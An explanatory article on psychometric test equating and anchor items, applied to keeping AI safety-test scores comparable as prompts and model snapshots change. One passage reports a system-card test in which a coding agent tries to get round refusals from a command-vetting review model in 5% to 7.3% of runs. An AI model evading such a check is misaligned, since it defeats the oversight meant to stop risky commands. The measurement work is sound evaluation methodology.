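# Test equating and anchor items: keeping safety scores comparable when the test questions change

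## Why scores change when the test changes

Test equating is the set of statistical methods exam boards use to compare scores from different versions of the same test. Admissions tests and licensing exams regularly come out in new versions, and no two versions are equally hard. Equating estimates how much harder or easier the new version is and corrects the scores, so that a candidate who sat the harder version is not disadvantaged. People who test AI models for safety face the same problem, which is harder for them because the models change as well as the questions.

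Suppose a developer runs a safety test on its chat model every spring and autumn. The prompts ask for something harmful, or try to trick the model into helping with it, and the score is the share of prompts that get a safe response. In spring the model scores 90%. By autumn the developer has updated the model and replaced some of the prompts, and the score is 86%. The model may have become less safe, the new prompts may be harder to handle, or both, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

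An item is one test question. In a safety test, it is one prompt together with its scoring rule, because a stricter grader makes the same prompt harder to pass. The pool is all the items on hand, and a form is the set of items given to a model on one occasion. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model that its developer keeps updating, so a product name alone doesn't identify a snapshot. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (2026), a safety report published with the release, OpenAI warned that it continually updates its models, and that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

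Now write P(M, F) for the safe-response rate of snapshot M on form F, with 1 for spring and 2 for autumn. Then:

$$\underbrace{P(M_2,F_2)-P(M_1,F_1)}_{\text{observed change}}=\underbrace{P(M_2,F_1)-P(M_1,F_1)}_{\text{model change}}+\underbrace{P(M_2,F_2)-P(M_2,F_1)}_{\text{change in test difficulty}}$$

The developer knows that the left side is 86 − 90 = −4 points. Both terms on the right contain P(M₂, F₁), the pass rate the autumn snapshot would have had on the spring form, which nobody measured. It has a plus sign in one term and a minus sign in the other, so it cancels, and every value of it fits the data equally well.

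| Autumn snapshot on spring form (not measured) | Model change | Effect of the new form on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −10 | +6 |
| 86% | −4 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | −4 |
| 94% | +4 | −8 |

Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that more data of the same kind cannot determine a single answer. Adding prompts to both forms would make the 90 and the 86 more precise, but it would not show which possibility in the table is correct. That requires some overlap between the two occasions, either a model that takes both forms or items that appear on both.

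Kolen (1988), in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, described a 40-item school test whose mean score rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, with a different form each year. Without further information, Kolen wrote, it is impossible to know whether the form got easier, the students got better, or some of each. He also considered rescaling every sitting to an average of 50, which removes differences between forms but also removes any trend in the students. Ranking each new model only against its contemporaries has the same defect, because a model can hold its place on a leaderboard while the whole field gets less safe.

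OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether a coding agent respects a refusal from Auto-review, a second model that vets risky commands before they run. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI added an appendix with results on "slightly updated" versions of several tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 7.3%. The updated items may be harder, and some of the gap may be chance, since a repeat of the same test seldom gives exactly the same rate. The model tested may also have been a later snapshot, because OpenAI notes that its comparison values may reflect later versions of older models. OpenAI did not say how much each of these contributed. It also ran the GPT-6 models on the updated version, so comparisons within the appendix are more reliable than comparisons between the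 appendix and the main card.

### Why the pool cannot stay fixed

The simplest solution would be never to change the test, and benchmark builders have mostly worked that way. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional benchmark as a fixed test set that researchers reuse so that results stay comparable. But a fixed safety test becomes less useful over time for two reasons.

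Scores can change because of leakage, which happens when test items, or close copies of them, reach a model's training data or its developers. The model can then pass those items without having become any safer on prompts it hasn't seen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared safety filters, which are models that flag harmful prompts, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the filter with the highest overall accuracy, scored 57.2 points lower on the new prompts. The paper raises leakage as an explanation, which is plausible. But the public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones placed the request in a context that the filter had to interpret. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because the new prompts were harder, and the comparison doesn't show how much.

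The other is saturation, where nearly every model passes (or fails) the items, so the scores no longer distinguish between models. In the GPT-5 system card (2025), OpenAI reported that its recent models performed close to perfectly on its standard set of requests for disallowed content, and that the set no longer gave a useful signal of incremental changes. A model that scores 99.8% has almost no room to show improvement, and it could get noticeably worse on harder requests without its score changing. OpenAI introduced a harder set built around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well.

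When developers replace items because models pass them too easily, they make the replacements harder on purpose. An unchanged model should therefore score lower right after a refresh, but a model whose score drops by the expected amount could still have become worse.

Developers also change their tests as threats change. Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026 to reflect new kinds of adversarial behaviour. Scores can change because graders improve, too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card reports refined automated grading and updated query sets, and cautions that the results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards, so outsiders can't use the cards to track a trend. In July 2026, the blogger thezvi complained in *GPT-5.6* that many of OpenAI's measurements were incompatible with past system cards because the methods had changed.

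### What exam programmes did about it

Large exam programmes have dealt with this problem for about a century. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces the origins of equating to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test that the US military used to select recruits in the First World War. Its makers wanted several forms to prevent cheating. They assigned items to the forms at random, which made the forms roughly equal in difficulty, checked the difficulties against data, and treated raw scores on the forms they kept as interchangeable. This method requires all the items to exist at the start, so it does not help with an autumn form that includes prompts written later to replace ones that had leaked or become too easy.

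The SAT, the American college admissions test, needed a way to compare scores from forms given on different dates. It had two editions in 1938, and in 1941 it began equating forms through anchor items, which are questions that appear on two or more forms so that the forms can be compared. Security is still a main reason for new forms, because a student who retakes the test and sees the same questions may score higher just from having seen them before.

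In Kolen's example, an equating study finds that Form 2 is one point easier than Form 1 at every score level. A 29 on Form 2 then reflects the same achievement as a 28 on Form 1, and both candidates receive the same reported score. If Form 3 is a point easier again, a 30 on Form 3 is also equivalent. In the safety example, if the developer learns that the autumn form is three points harder than the spring form for models scoring around 90%, then 86% in autumn corresponds to 89% in spring, and the model's own change is a fall of one point rather than four. The hard part is finding that three-point difference, and Kolen warned that when the assumptions fail, equating can do more harm than leaving the raw scores alone.

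### Equating and looser kinds of linking

Linking is any method that relates scores or scales from two tests. Equating, the strictest kind, makes scores from two forms of the same test interchangeable for any purpose. Moses distinguishes equating from two weaker goals, comparable scales and prediction. To make scales comparable, the analyst lines up two score distributions so that, for example, the 80th percentile on one test matches the 80th percentile on the other. The match holds for the group that supplied the data but may not hold for another. In prediction, the analyst uses a score on one test to make the best guess at a score on a different one.

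Equating differs from other ways of linking test scores because it requires the tests to cover the same content. Kolen wrote that equating adjusts for differences in difficulty, not content. School test batteries that put eight-year-olds and twelve-year-olds on one scale use much of the same mathematics as equating, but the children answer questions about different material, so their scores are comparable without being interchangeable.

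AI research does not always distinguish equating from looser kinds of linking. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) has a step called "score equating", which fits one rising curve per benchmark, relating a model's position on a shared ability scale to its expected score. By Moses's classification this is a looser link, because the benchmarks are different tests. The method may work well for ranking models, but it does not show that 70% on one benchmark means the same as some matching score on another. A safety team needs that stronger claim to say "this model would have scored 89% on last spring's test".

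### What equating requires

Equating usually has five requirements, though Moses stresses that they are aspirations no real pair of forms is likely to meet perfectly. Critics have called them vague, impossible or unnecessary. The critics are partly right, since two forms that met all five exactly would be so alike that they would hardly need equating. The requirements are still useful as a list of ways a link between forms can fail.

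Both forms of the test must measure the same construct, or underlying quality. A spring form made of blunt one-message requests and an autumn form full of long manipulative conversations measure different things about a model, and correcting for difficulty can't make their scores comparable. This requirement conflicts with the wish to keep the test up to date with new threats.

The forms should also be equally reliable, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test-takers instead of chance. Moses adds that reliability should be high. For a safety test, equal reliability requires, among other things, forms of similar length. A model with a true safe-response rate of 90% will typically score about 3 points off that rate on a form of 100 independent prompts, and under 1 point off on a form of 2,000. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*,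 a critical note on the list, treats this requirement as more of a convenience and objects that the psychometrician Frederic Lord, the source of much of the theory, did not include it.

Symmetry means that the conversion from autumn to spring scores must be the exact reverse of the conversion from spring to autumn. If 86% in autumn becomes 89% in spring, then 89% in spring must become 86% in autumn. Predicting one score from the other does not meet this requirement. If two forms have the same average and spread and a correlation of 0.8, the best prediction for a model 10 points above average on one form is 8 points above average on the other. Predicting back from 8 gives 6.4 rather than the original 10.

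Equity means that a test-taker should have no reason to prefer one form of a test over another. The Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) calls it a tenet rather than a requirement. Formally, equity holds when test-takers at any given trait level (their position on the quantity measured) have the same distribution of equated scores on both forms, not just the same average. When the test-taker is a language model, its developer may still prefer one form. If a release rule demands 90% and a model's true rate is 87% on either form, the model has roughly a 23% chance of reaching 90% by luck on a 100-prompt form, but less than a one in ten thousand chance on a 2,000-prompt form. The developer would much prefer the short form even though the two are equally difficult, so equity fails because the forms differ in reliability.

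Population invariance means that the score conversion should be the same whichever group of test-takers the analyst uses to estimate it. For a safety test, the autumn form must be harder by the same amount for one developer's models as for another's. If it is three points harder for the first and one point easier for the second, no single correction is right for both. Whether language models meet this condition closely enough is an empirical question.

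Moses's own list has a sixth entry, equal conditions of measurement, which means the same instructions, timing, aids and scoring procedures. In a safety test, the conditions include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the reasoning effort and the grader. Changing any of them between spring and autumn can change the score even if every test prompt stays the same.

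## Common models and common items: two ways to link forms

Exam programmes collect the data that connect two forms using standard plans called equating designs. Some designs connect the forms through people, either by giving both forms to the same people or by giving one form to each of two equivalent groups. Others use anchor items. The table shows who takes what in the main designs Moses describes.

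| Design | First group takes | Second group takes |
|---|---|---|
| Single group | Both forms | (no second group) |
| Counterbalanced | Spring form, then autumn form | Autumn form, then spring form |
| Randomly equivalent groups | Spring form | Autumn form |
| Nonequivalent groups with anchor test | Spring form and anchor items | Autumn form and the same anchor items |
| Common items linked to a calibrated pool | Items that enter the pool | Some of those pool items, plus new items |

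In the single-group design, the same people take both forms, so any difference between their averages must come from the forms, provided that taking one form doesn't change how people do on the next. But people get tired, run out of time and learn from the questions they have just seen. It's also hard to find candidates willing to sit a long exam twice.

The counterbalanced design deals with order by splitting the group at random and reversing the order of the forms for one half. Suppose the autumn form comes out three points harder among people who took it second and one point harder among people who took it first. If going second lowers scores equally on both forms, the autumn form is two points harder and going second lowers scores by one point. If the effect of going second differs between forms, the analyst can keep only the form each person took first, discarding half the data.

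The remaining design uses randomly equivalent groups. Large programmes usually hand out the two forms in alternation, which makes the groups more alike than drawing lots would. Fatigue and practice can't interfere, but the design fails if the assignment isn't random. If scores on the two forms correlate at 0.8, it takes five times as many people on each form to estimate the difference in averages as precisely as a single group would. The old form must also still be secret, because half the candidates will take it. The ACT, another American college admissions test, uses this design, and so has the SAT since its 2016 redesign.

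Before 2016 the SAT used the nonequivalent groups design, which suits groups that take their forms on different dates and may differ in ability. Both groups also take a set of anchor items. If the autumn group does worse on the anchor than the spring group, the analyst attributes part of its lower score to the group's ability and the rest to the form's difficulty. Neither group took the other's form, so the analyst has to assume that the relationship between anchor scores and form scores is the same in both groups. This assumption fails if the anchor covers different content from the forms, or if one group has seen the anchor items before.

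With a calibrated pool, the anchor items can come from any earlier form. Calibration means estimating item properties, such as difficulty, from people's responses. A programme builds a new form from calibrated items and new ones. It then places the new items on the existing scale using item response theory (IRT), a family of models that predict a test-taker's chance of passing an item from their trait level and the item's properties. This works only if the IRT model fits the responses and the old items are still as hard as they were when the programme calibrated them.

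In pre-equating, a programme calibrates all the items in advance and equates a form before anyone takes it. Moses reports that experts usually advise against this, because an item may perform differently in a new position or alongside different items. Pre-equating makes sense mainly when a programme needs the conversion before test day.

### Running the old snapshot on the new form

The single-group design is awkward for people but works well for language models. A snapshot with frozen weights doesn't learn from the prompts it answers, and if each prompt starts a new conversation, it doesn't remember earlier ones. The spring snapshot can therefore take the autumn form months later without effects from fatigue or practice. Order matters only if the tester lets information carry over between prompts, such as by putting several in one conversation or leaving on a feature that stores notes between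 sessions.

If the developer still has the spring snapshot, it can measure drift, the change in behaviour from one snapshot to the next, with no equating at all. It runs both snapshots on the autumn form and subtracts:

$$\text{drift on the autumn form}=P(M_2,F_2)-P(M_1,F_2)$$

Suppose the spring snapshot scores 87% on the autumn form. Drift is then 86 − 87, a fall of one point, and the rest of the drop comes from the harder form. Both snapshots were tested on the same prompts, so the difference between them doesn't depend on how hard the prompts were. The developer should run both at the same time with the same grader and settings, and repeat the runs because a model's answers vary each time.

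Running the new snapshot on the old form would also link the two occasions, but the spring prompts may have leaked into its training data by then. The spring snapshot can't have trained on prompts written after its training ended.

Running the old snapshot on the new form can exaggerate improvement if the developer chose the new prompts because the old snapshot failed them. Developers often write new prompts by looking for cases their current model gets wrong, as OpenAI did when it replaced its saturated set. Suppose two equally safe snapshots each fail 10% of prompts, independently of each other. If the new form consists only of prompts the old snapshot failed, the old snapshot scores near 0% and the new one scores 90%, although the new one is no safer. The developer can avoid this by choosing prompts without using the old snapshot's results, or by filtering them with a different model.

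### When the old snapshot can't carry the link

Rerunning a snapshot works only if it still exists and still behaves as it did. The provider may have retired it, added a filter or changed the system prompt. The endpoint, the address outsiders use to query the model, may also now serve a later version under the same name. A tester can check for such changes by rerunning the old snapshot on the old form. If it no longer scores about 90%, something other than the form has changed. OpenAI's two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would be a single-group design if the same snapshot had produced both, but OpenAI didn't establish that it did.

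Cost can also rule out a rerun, especially for long agent tasks or tests that need human graders, and it grows with the length of the series. If a developer releases twelve snapshots, each with a new form, and runs every earlier snapshot on every new form, it needs 78 runs in total. Rerunning only the previous snapshot reduces the total to 23. But then each step of the trend is measured on a different form, and the steps can't simply be added together, because a two-point fall on an easy form may reflect a different change in the model from a two-point fall on a hard one. Comparing the first snapshot with the twelfth requires a common scale.

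A developer without the old snapshot can either keep some prompts on both forms as anchor items or run a reference panel on both forms. A reference panel is a fixed set of models that the developer runs on items to calibrate them. Open-weight models are good candidates because a tester can keep its own copy, which nobody else can retire or alter. The developer can run the panel on new prompts before the next snapshot exists, which makes pre-equating practical.

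The two methods can fail in different ways. With common items, the developer assumes that the anchor prompts are still as hard as before for a model at the same trait level, but leakage can make this false. With common models, the developer assumes that the new form is harder by the same amount for the product being tested as for the panel. That may be wrong if the panel consists of small open models and the product is a much stronger one trained by different methods.

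The panel should also include models at the ability level where the developer needs to compare scores. In simulations reported in *Impacts of Differences in Group Abilities and Anchor Test Features* (Laukaityte and Wiberg, 2024), equating gave large errors at high scores when it used only weaker test-takers, and at low scores when it used only stronger ones. A later section discusses uncertainty and how many models a panel needs.

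### Linking benchmarks through shared models

The best-known example of linking through common models in AI concerns capabilities rather than safety. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four in five of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because the others do more to connect the benchmarks to each other. They then fitted this equation:

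$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

Here C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

Suppose every slope is 1, and model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one. The hard benchmark is then two units more difficult than the easy one. Model B, which never took the easy benchmark, scores 88% on the hard one, so its ability is two units above A's and four units above the easy benchmark's difficulty. The equation therefore predicts that B would score 98% on the easy benchmark. If no model had taken both benchmarks, the analyst could move one benchmark and its models up or down the scale without fitting the scores any worse, which is the same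 identification problem as with the spring and autumn scores.

Even with plenty of overlap, the scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 2.65.

Like the link in *Balance of Benchmarks*, this is not equating, because the benchmarks are different tests. Many of the scores also came from outside sources that ran the models with different setups, which breaks the requirement of equal conditions. Population invariance fails too. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On the image-based GeoBench, Gemini models tended to beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. A conversion between those two benchmarks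 would therefore depend on whose models the analyst used to estimate it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the single capability number is a simplification, and it serves their purpose of following broad trends.

Two forms of one safety test have a better chance, because the developer can write them to the same specification and run every model the same way. They could still share one weakness of the index. Ho and colleagues think their index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet and most scores fall on the flat bottom of the curve. If nearly every panel model failed a new safety form, the estimate of its difficulty would be equally poor.

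### Choosing the anchor items

An anchor can be internal or external. Internal anchor items are part of the form and count towards the score. Scores on them usually correlate more strongly with scores on the whole form, but analysts have to keep the items in similar positions on both forms and check whether any work differently for one group. External anchor items form a separate section that doesn't count, so a programme can drop them if something goes wrong. Candidates who recognise the section may not try as hard, so programmes disguise it.

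Laukaityte and Wiberg describe how Sweden's university admissions test uses anchor questions. Each candidate gets five parts of 40 questions. One part doesn't count toward the score and contains either anchor or trial questions, and candidates aren't told which part it is. For security, only about 2,000 of the 40,000 to 75,000 people at each sitting see an anchor. A safety team can do something similar by running a set of held-back prompts alongside the form and leaving them out of the published score. The held-back prompts should look like the others, because a model may respond differently to prompts in an outdated format.

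Moses recommends an anchor that represents the full form. If a third of the form consists of long manipulative conversations, an anchor of single blunt requests would miss any drift in how the model handles the conversations. *Equating of Mixed-Format Tests in Large-Scale Assessments* compares designs for tests that combine multiple-choice questions with written answers. Systematic error (bias) was much larger when the anchor had only multiple-choice questions, and also when it included written answers that nobody had rescored. The design with the smallest overall error used no anchor and combined single and equivalent groups. Most safety tests grade free text, so a developer that relies on anchor prompts should save the spring responses and have the autumn grader score them again.

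Early advice was to make the anchor a miniature of the whole test, with the same spread of easy and hard items. Sinharay and Holland (2006), in *Choice of Anchor Test in Equating*, later found that anchors with a narrower spread of difficulty seemed to perform as well. In *The Effects of Different Types of Anchor Tests on Observed Score Equating* (2009), which used real test data, anchors of mostly medium difficulty were generally more accurate than miniatures. The anchor's average difficulty should still be similar to the form's. In simulations by Laukaityte and Wiberg, an easier anchor made equating worse, so it is risky to fill a safety anchor with old prompts that nearly every model now passes.

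The usual rule is that an anchor should have at least 20 items or 20% of the test. Moses credits the rule to Angoff in 1971, while Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, credit Coffman in the same year. In their version the larger number applies, so a 60-item form needs 20 anchor items and a 500-item form needs 100. There is little evidence for exactly 20. Weber and colleagues cite a 1988 comparison in which anchors of 10 to 30 items all worked well and an anchor of five failed. In their own simulations, a longer test partly made up for a smaller share of anchor items, and increasing either had diminishing returns.

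Ricker and von Davier (2007), in *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results*, compared several equating methods at different anchor lengths, using an equating based on equivalent groups as the benchmark. Bias tended to grow as the anchor got shorter. Length had less effect on two methods, both of which use anchor scores to estimate how each group would have done on the form it didn't take.

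Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, measured the effect of anchor length using 1,000 real exams. They split each exam into two forms with some shared questions, gave the forms to different groups of candidates, and compared the estimated conversion with the one from all candidates' answers. For one standard method, with 2,000 candidates per form and the largest ability gap between groups (about 0.8 standard deviations on average), the median error was 6.5% of the form's marks when 18% of the form was shared and 3.3% when 40% was. Anchor length made almost no difference when the groups were random, and it mattered much less for one of the IRT methods.

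This was one of the methods Ricker and von Davier found less sensitive to anchor length, so that advantage doesn't seem to hold in every setting. In *Exploring Alternative Test Form Linking Designs With Modified Equating Sample Size*, which linked forms to a calibrated pool, halving both the anchor length and the number of test-takers per anchor item had no practical impact.

These results suggest that anchor length matters most when the groups are far apart. For a safety team, the groups are two model snapshots, and the team doesn't know how far apart they are until it has linked the forms. A short anchor could work well through a run of minor updates and then produce a badly wrong link after a major one.

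Exam rules are also designed for hundreds or thousands of candidates, whose individual luck averages out. A single snapshot answering 20 anchor prompts gives only 20 results, so if its true pass rate is 90%, its anchor score will typically be off by nearly 7 points. The difference between two such snapshots' scores will typically be off by more than 9 points, or somewhat less if they tend to fail the same prompts. With 400 anchor prompts, the error in the difference falls to about 2 points, still twice the one-point drift in the spring and autumn example.

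## Equating from total scores

The oldest equating methods use only each test-taker's total score. When one group has taken both forms, or two equivalent groups have each taken one, the standard methods are mean, linear and equipercentile equating. They differ in how much they allow the gap in difficulty between the forms to vary from low scores to high ones.

In mean equating the gap is the same at every score:

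$$y = x-\mu_X+\mu_Y$$

Here x is a score on the new form, y is the matching score on the old form, and μ is the group's average on each form. In Kolen's example, a group averages 72 on Form 1 and 77 on Form 2. Form 2 is five points easier, so a 70 on Form 2 corresponds to a 65 on Form 1.

Linear equating lets the gap grow or shrink steadily along the scale. It matches the standard deviations of the two forms (s, the typical distance from the average) as well as the averages:

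$$y=\mu_Y+\frac{s_Y}{s_X}\,(x-\mu_X)$$

If the standard deviation in Kolen's example is 9 on Form 1 and 10 on Form 2, an 87 on Form 2 converts to 81 on Form 1, and a 67 converts to 63. Form 2 is then six points easier for a candidate who scores 87 on it and four points easier for one who scores 67.

Equipercentile equating allows the difference in difficulty between two forms to vary in any way across the score range. It matches a score x on the new form to the old-form score y that has the same share of the group at or below it, so y = G⁻¹(F(x)), where F(x) is the share at or below x on the new form and G is the same function for the old form. Kolen shows this with two forms of a 40-item ACT mathematics test that more than 3,000 people took. A 20 on Form 2 and a 17 on Form 1 both fall just below the middle of the group, so they match. A 25 on Form 2 matches a 23 on Form 1.

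Equipercentile equating is more flexible than mean and linear equating but requires more data. Albano (2016) notes in *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to a free equating program, that it estimates a separate value for every score on the form, so chance affects it more than the other two methods. Analysts usually smooth out bumps in the score distributions, which reduces random error but adds a little bias.

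### Linking two panels through an anchor

None of these formulas works when the groups differ in ability. Suppose a developer gives the old 100-prompt form to an older panel of models and the new form to a newer panel. Both forms include the same 20 anchor prompts.

| | Average on its own form (SD) | Average on the anchor (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Old panel, old form | 70 (10) | 14 (2) |
| New panel, new form | 72 (10) | 15 (2) |

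Mean equating assumes that the panels are equally good, which would make the new form two points easier. But the new panel also did better on the anchor prompts, which were the same for both panels.

Chained linear equating applies the linear formula twice. The developer uses the new panel's results to convert a new-form score into an anchor score, v:

$$v = 15+\tfrac{2}{10}(x-72)$$

Then it uses the old panel's results to convert the anchor score into an old-form score:

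$$y = 70+\tfrac{10}{2}(v-14)$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives:

$$y = 70+5\,\big[\,1+0.2\,(x-72)\,\big]=x+3$$

The new form is therefore 3 points harder, so a score on it corresponds to a score 3 points higher on the old form. The new panel's average of 72 is equivalent to 75 on the old form, where the old panel averaged 70. The raw gain of 2 points is a gain of 5 points on the old form's scale.

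The new panel scores one point higher than the old panel on the anchor, which is half a standard deviation, so chained equating estimates that it would also score half a standard deviation, or five points, higher on the old form. This assumes that the link between each form and the anchor would be the same in both panels. For example, if the old panel had taken the new form, its scores would have lined up with the anchor just as the new panel's did.

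The conversion also turns a 99 on the new form into an impossible 102. Linear methods can produce such scores near the ends of the scale, while ordinary equipercentile equating avoids them by matching the top score on one form to the top score on the other. This matters for safety tests, where scores near 100% are common.

### What Tucker and Levine equating assume

Tucker and Levine equating estimate directly how each group would have done on the form it did not take. For the new panel's average on the old form, the calculation is:

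$$\text{estimated average}=70+\gamma\,(15-14)$$

The multiplier γ converts a gap on the anchor into a gap on the full form. Chained equating does not use γ explicitly, but for this average it gives the same answer as setting γ to the ratio of the standard deviations. In the table, r is the correlation between anchor scores and form scores in the old panel. The Levine formula is for an internal anchor.

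| Method | γ | Assumption about the panel that did not take the form |
|---|---|---|
| Chained linear | s_Y / s_V | The linear link between form and anchor is the same as in the other panel |
| Tucker | r × s_Y / s_V | The line that predicts form scores from anchor scores is the same, and so is the scatter around it |
| Levine | (1/r) × s_Y / s_V | True scores on form and anchor correlate perfectly and follow the same line, and measurement error is equally large |

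A true score is the average a test-taker would reach over many equivalent tests, with luck averaged out. In the example s_Y / s_V is 5, so the methods give these estimates of the new panel's gain:

| Correlation between anchor and form | Tucker | Chained linear | Levine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 |

Subtracting the raw gain of 2 from each method's estimated gain shows how much harder the new form is by that method. At a correlation of 0.4, the two forms come out equally difficult under Tucker equating, and with a weaker anchor the new form would come out easier.

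Tucker equating underestimates the gap between the panels because anchor scores are partly luck. Suppose a model from each panel scores 14 on the anchor. That is average for the old panel, so the old panel's model is probably average. It is below average for the new panel, so the new panel's model is more likely to be a better one that was unlucky on a prompt or two, and it would probably score higher on the old form. Tucker equating predicts the same old-form score for both. The more luck there is in the anchor scores, the flatter the prediction line and the smaller the estimated gap between the panels. If the line were completely flat, the method would treat the panels as equal and attribute the whole raw difference to the forms.

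Levine equating corrects for luck in the scores by dividing by the correlation between the anchor and the form, whereas Tucker equating multiplies by it. This correction is right if luck is the only reason the correlation is weak, but it makes the equating worse if the correlation is weak because the anchor measures something else.

Another of Kolen's examples shows how an anchor can mislead when its mix of item types differs from the test's. Group A passes 70% of one type of item and 80% of another, while Group B passes 80% of the first and 70% of the second, so both average 75% on a test split evenly between the types. If three quarters of the anchor items are of the first type, Group A averages 72.5% on the anchor and Group B 77.5%. On a 20-item anchor that is a one-point gap, the same as in the worked example. If the two types were blunt requests and manipulative conversations, chained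 equating would show a five-point gain in safety that never happened, and Levine equating could produce a larger one.

The worked example's anchor would be suspect in practice. If a model passes 70% of 20 independent prompts on average, and the prompts are about equally hard, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 2. An anchor whose scores had only that much spread across models would give almost no information about which models are safer.

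### How large the errors are

Topczewski, Cui and colleagues (2013) compared Tucker equating with three versions of Levine equating in *A Comparison of Four Linear Equating Methods for the Common-Item Nonequivalent Groups*, a report from the testing organisation ACT. They used the properties of 75 English and 60 mathematics items from national tests to simulate answers from populations of 400,000 people. The English forms had 43 items each, 11 of them shared, and the mathematics forms had 35 each, 10 of them shared. The new groups either matched the old group or differed from it in average ability (by 0.1 or 0.25 standard deviations), in spread (by 10% or 25%), or in both. The team drew 2,000 samples of 200, 400 and 800 people from each population.

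Because the data were simulated, the team could compare each method's estimate with how the new group really did on the old form. All four methods were accurate when the groups matched. Tucker equating did comparatively well with 200 people and small differences between groups, since its multiplier varies least from sample to sample. When the groups' average ability differed by 0.25 standard deviations, Tucker equating had much larger errors than the other methods at every sample size, and a bigger sample did not always reduce them.

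In the English test with the larger ability gap, the new group's true advantage on the old form was 1.99 points. From the report's population figures, Tucker equating estimates this advantage at 1.45 points, and the Levine version closest to the formula above estimates it at 1.96. Chained linear equating, which the team did not include, would give 1.69. Tucker's shortfall of 0.54 points is about 1.3% of the marks, proportionally slightly more than the one-point drift in the spring and autumn example.

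The simulation favours Levine equating, however, because one underlying ability generated all the answers, so the anchor and the rest of the form measured the same thing, as Levine equating requires. Real exams meet this requirement less neatly, but the results were similar. In Benton and Carroll's 1,000 exams, chained linear equating was less biased than Tucker equating when the groups differed greatly, and methods that allow for error in the anchor were less biased still. Tucker-type methods did better only when the groups were random.

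Moses draws a similar conclusion from earlier research. Methods that predict form scores from the anchor, such as Tucker equating, have less total error than chained methods when group differences are small, but more otherwise. The choice makes no difference if the anchor correlates perfectly with the forms or if both groups have the same distribution of anchor scores. A developer could therefore run all three methods. Widely different results would be a sign that the panels differ and that the anchor is too weak to measure the difference.

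### When the group is ten models

All these formulas need scores from a group of test-takers. A developer with one spring snapshot and one autumn snapshot has only one total score from each, so it cannot calculate the standard deviations or correlations the formulas require. Running each snapshot a hundred times does not create a group, because the spread between runs reflects chance, not differences in safety.

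A panel of models can serve as the group, but it is small, and even the 200 in ACT's smallest samples would be a very large panel. Suppose the anchor in the worked example correlates 0.8 with each form. With 1,000 test-takers in each group, the three-point correction has a standard error (the typical error due to which test-takers happened to be in the groups) of about 0.3 points. With ten models in each panel, the standard error is about 3 points, as large as the correction itself. The real error may be larger, because models from the same developer tend to resemble each other, so ten of them may provide less information than ten unrelated models.

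The simplest option is identity equating, which leaves the scores unchanged. It has no random error, but its scores are off by the full difference in difficulty, which is 3 points here. So with two panels of ten models, identity equating and chained equating are about equally inaccurate. With 40 models in each panel, the standard error of the chained link would halve to about 1.5 points, and chained equating would be clearly better.

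Other remedies estimate fewer quantities from the data. Mean equating fixes the slope of the conversion at 1. If ten models take two forms that correlate 0.8, an estimated slope will typically be off by about 0.2, which adds two points of error for a model ten points from the panel's average. Mean equating avoids that error but is biased if the true slope is not 1. The nominal weights method sets γ to the ratio of form length to anchor length, here 100/20 = 5, so it doesn't need a correlation or standard deviation. Circle-arc equating fixes the endpoints of the conversion at the lowest and highest scores on both forms, estimates one point in the middle, and draws an arc through the three points.

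NCME's *Recent Scaling, Linking, & Equating Related Publications 2010–2022* (2022), a collection of abstracts from the American professional body for educational measurement, lists several tests of these remedies:

- Kim, von Davier and Haberman (2011) used real licensing exams with samples of 19 to 70 people. Averaging identity equating with an ordinary method did worse than the ordinary linear methods, because the forms differed markedly in difficulty.
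- Goodman, Dallas and Fan (2020) simulated groups of fewer than 20 and recommended nominal weights with either mean or circle-arc equating. More people or more anchor items improved the results most.
- Furter and Dwyer (2020) went down to ten people. Nominal weights slightly beat a simple item-level model for three of four ways of choosing the anchor. The item-level model slightly won when the anchor items were close in difficulty to the pass mark.
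- Kim, Livingston and Lewis (2011) borrowed information from equatings of other forms of the same test. This helped with samples of 50 or fewer when the new form was about as hard as its predecessor, and made the results worse when it was much harder.

The last result matters for safety teams because they deliberately replace saturated prompts with harder ones. Past forms are therefore a poor guide to the new form's difficulty, and identity equating will be least accurate.

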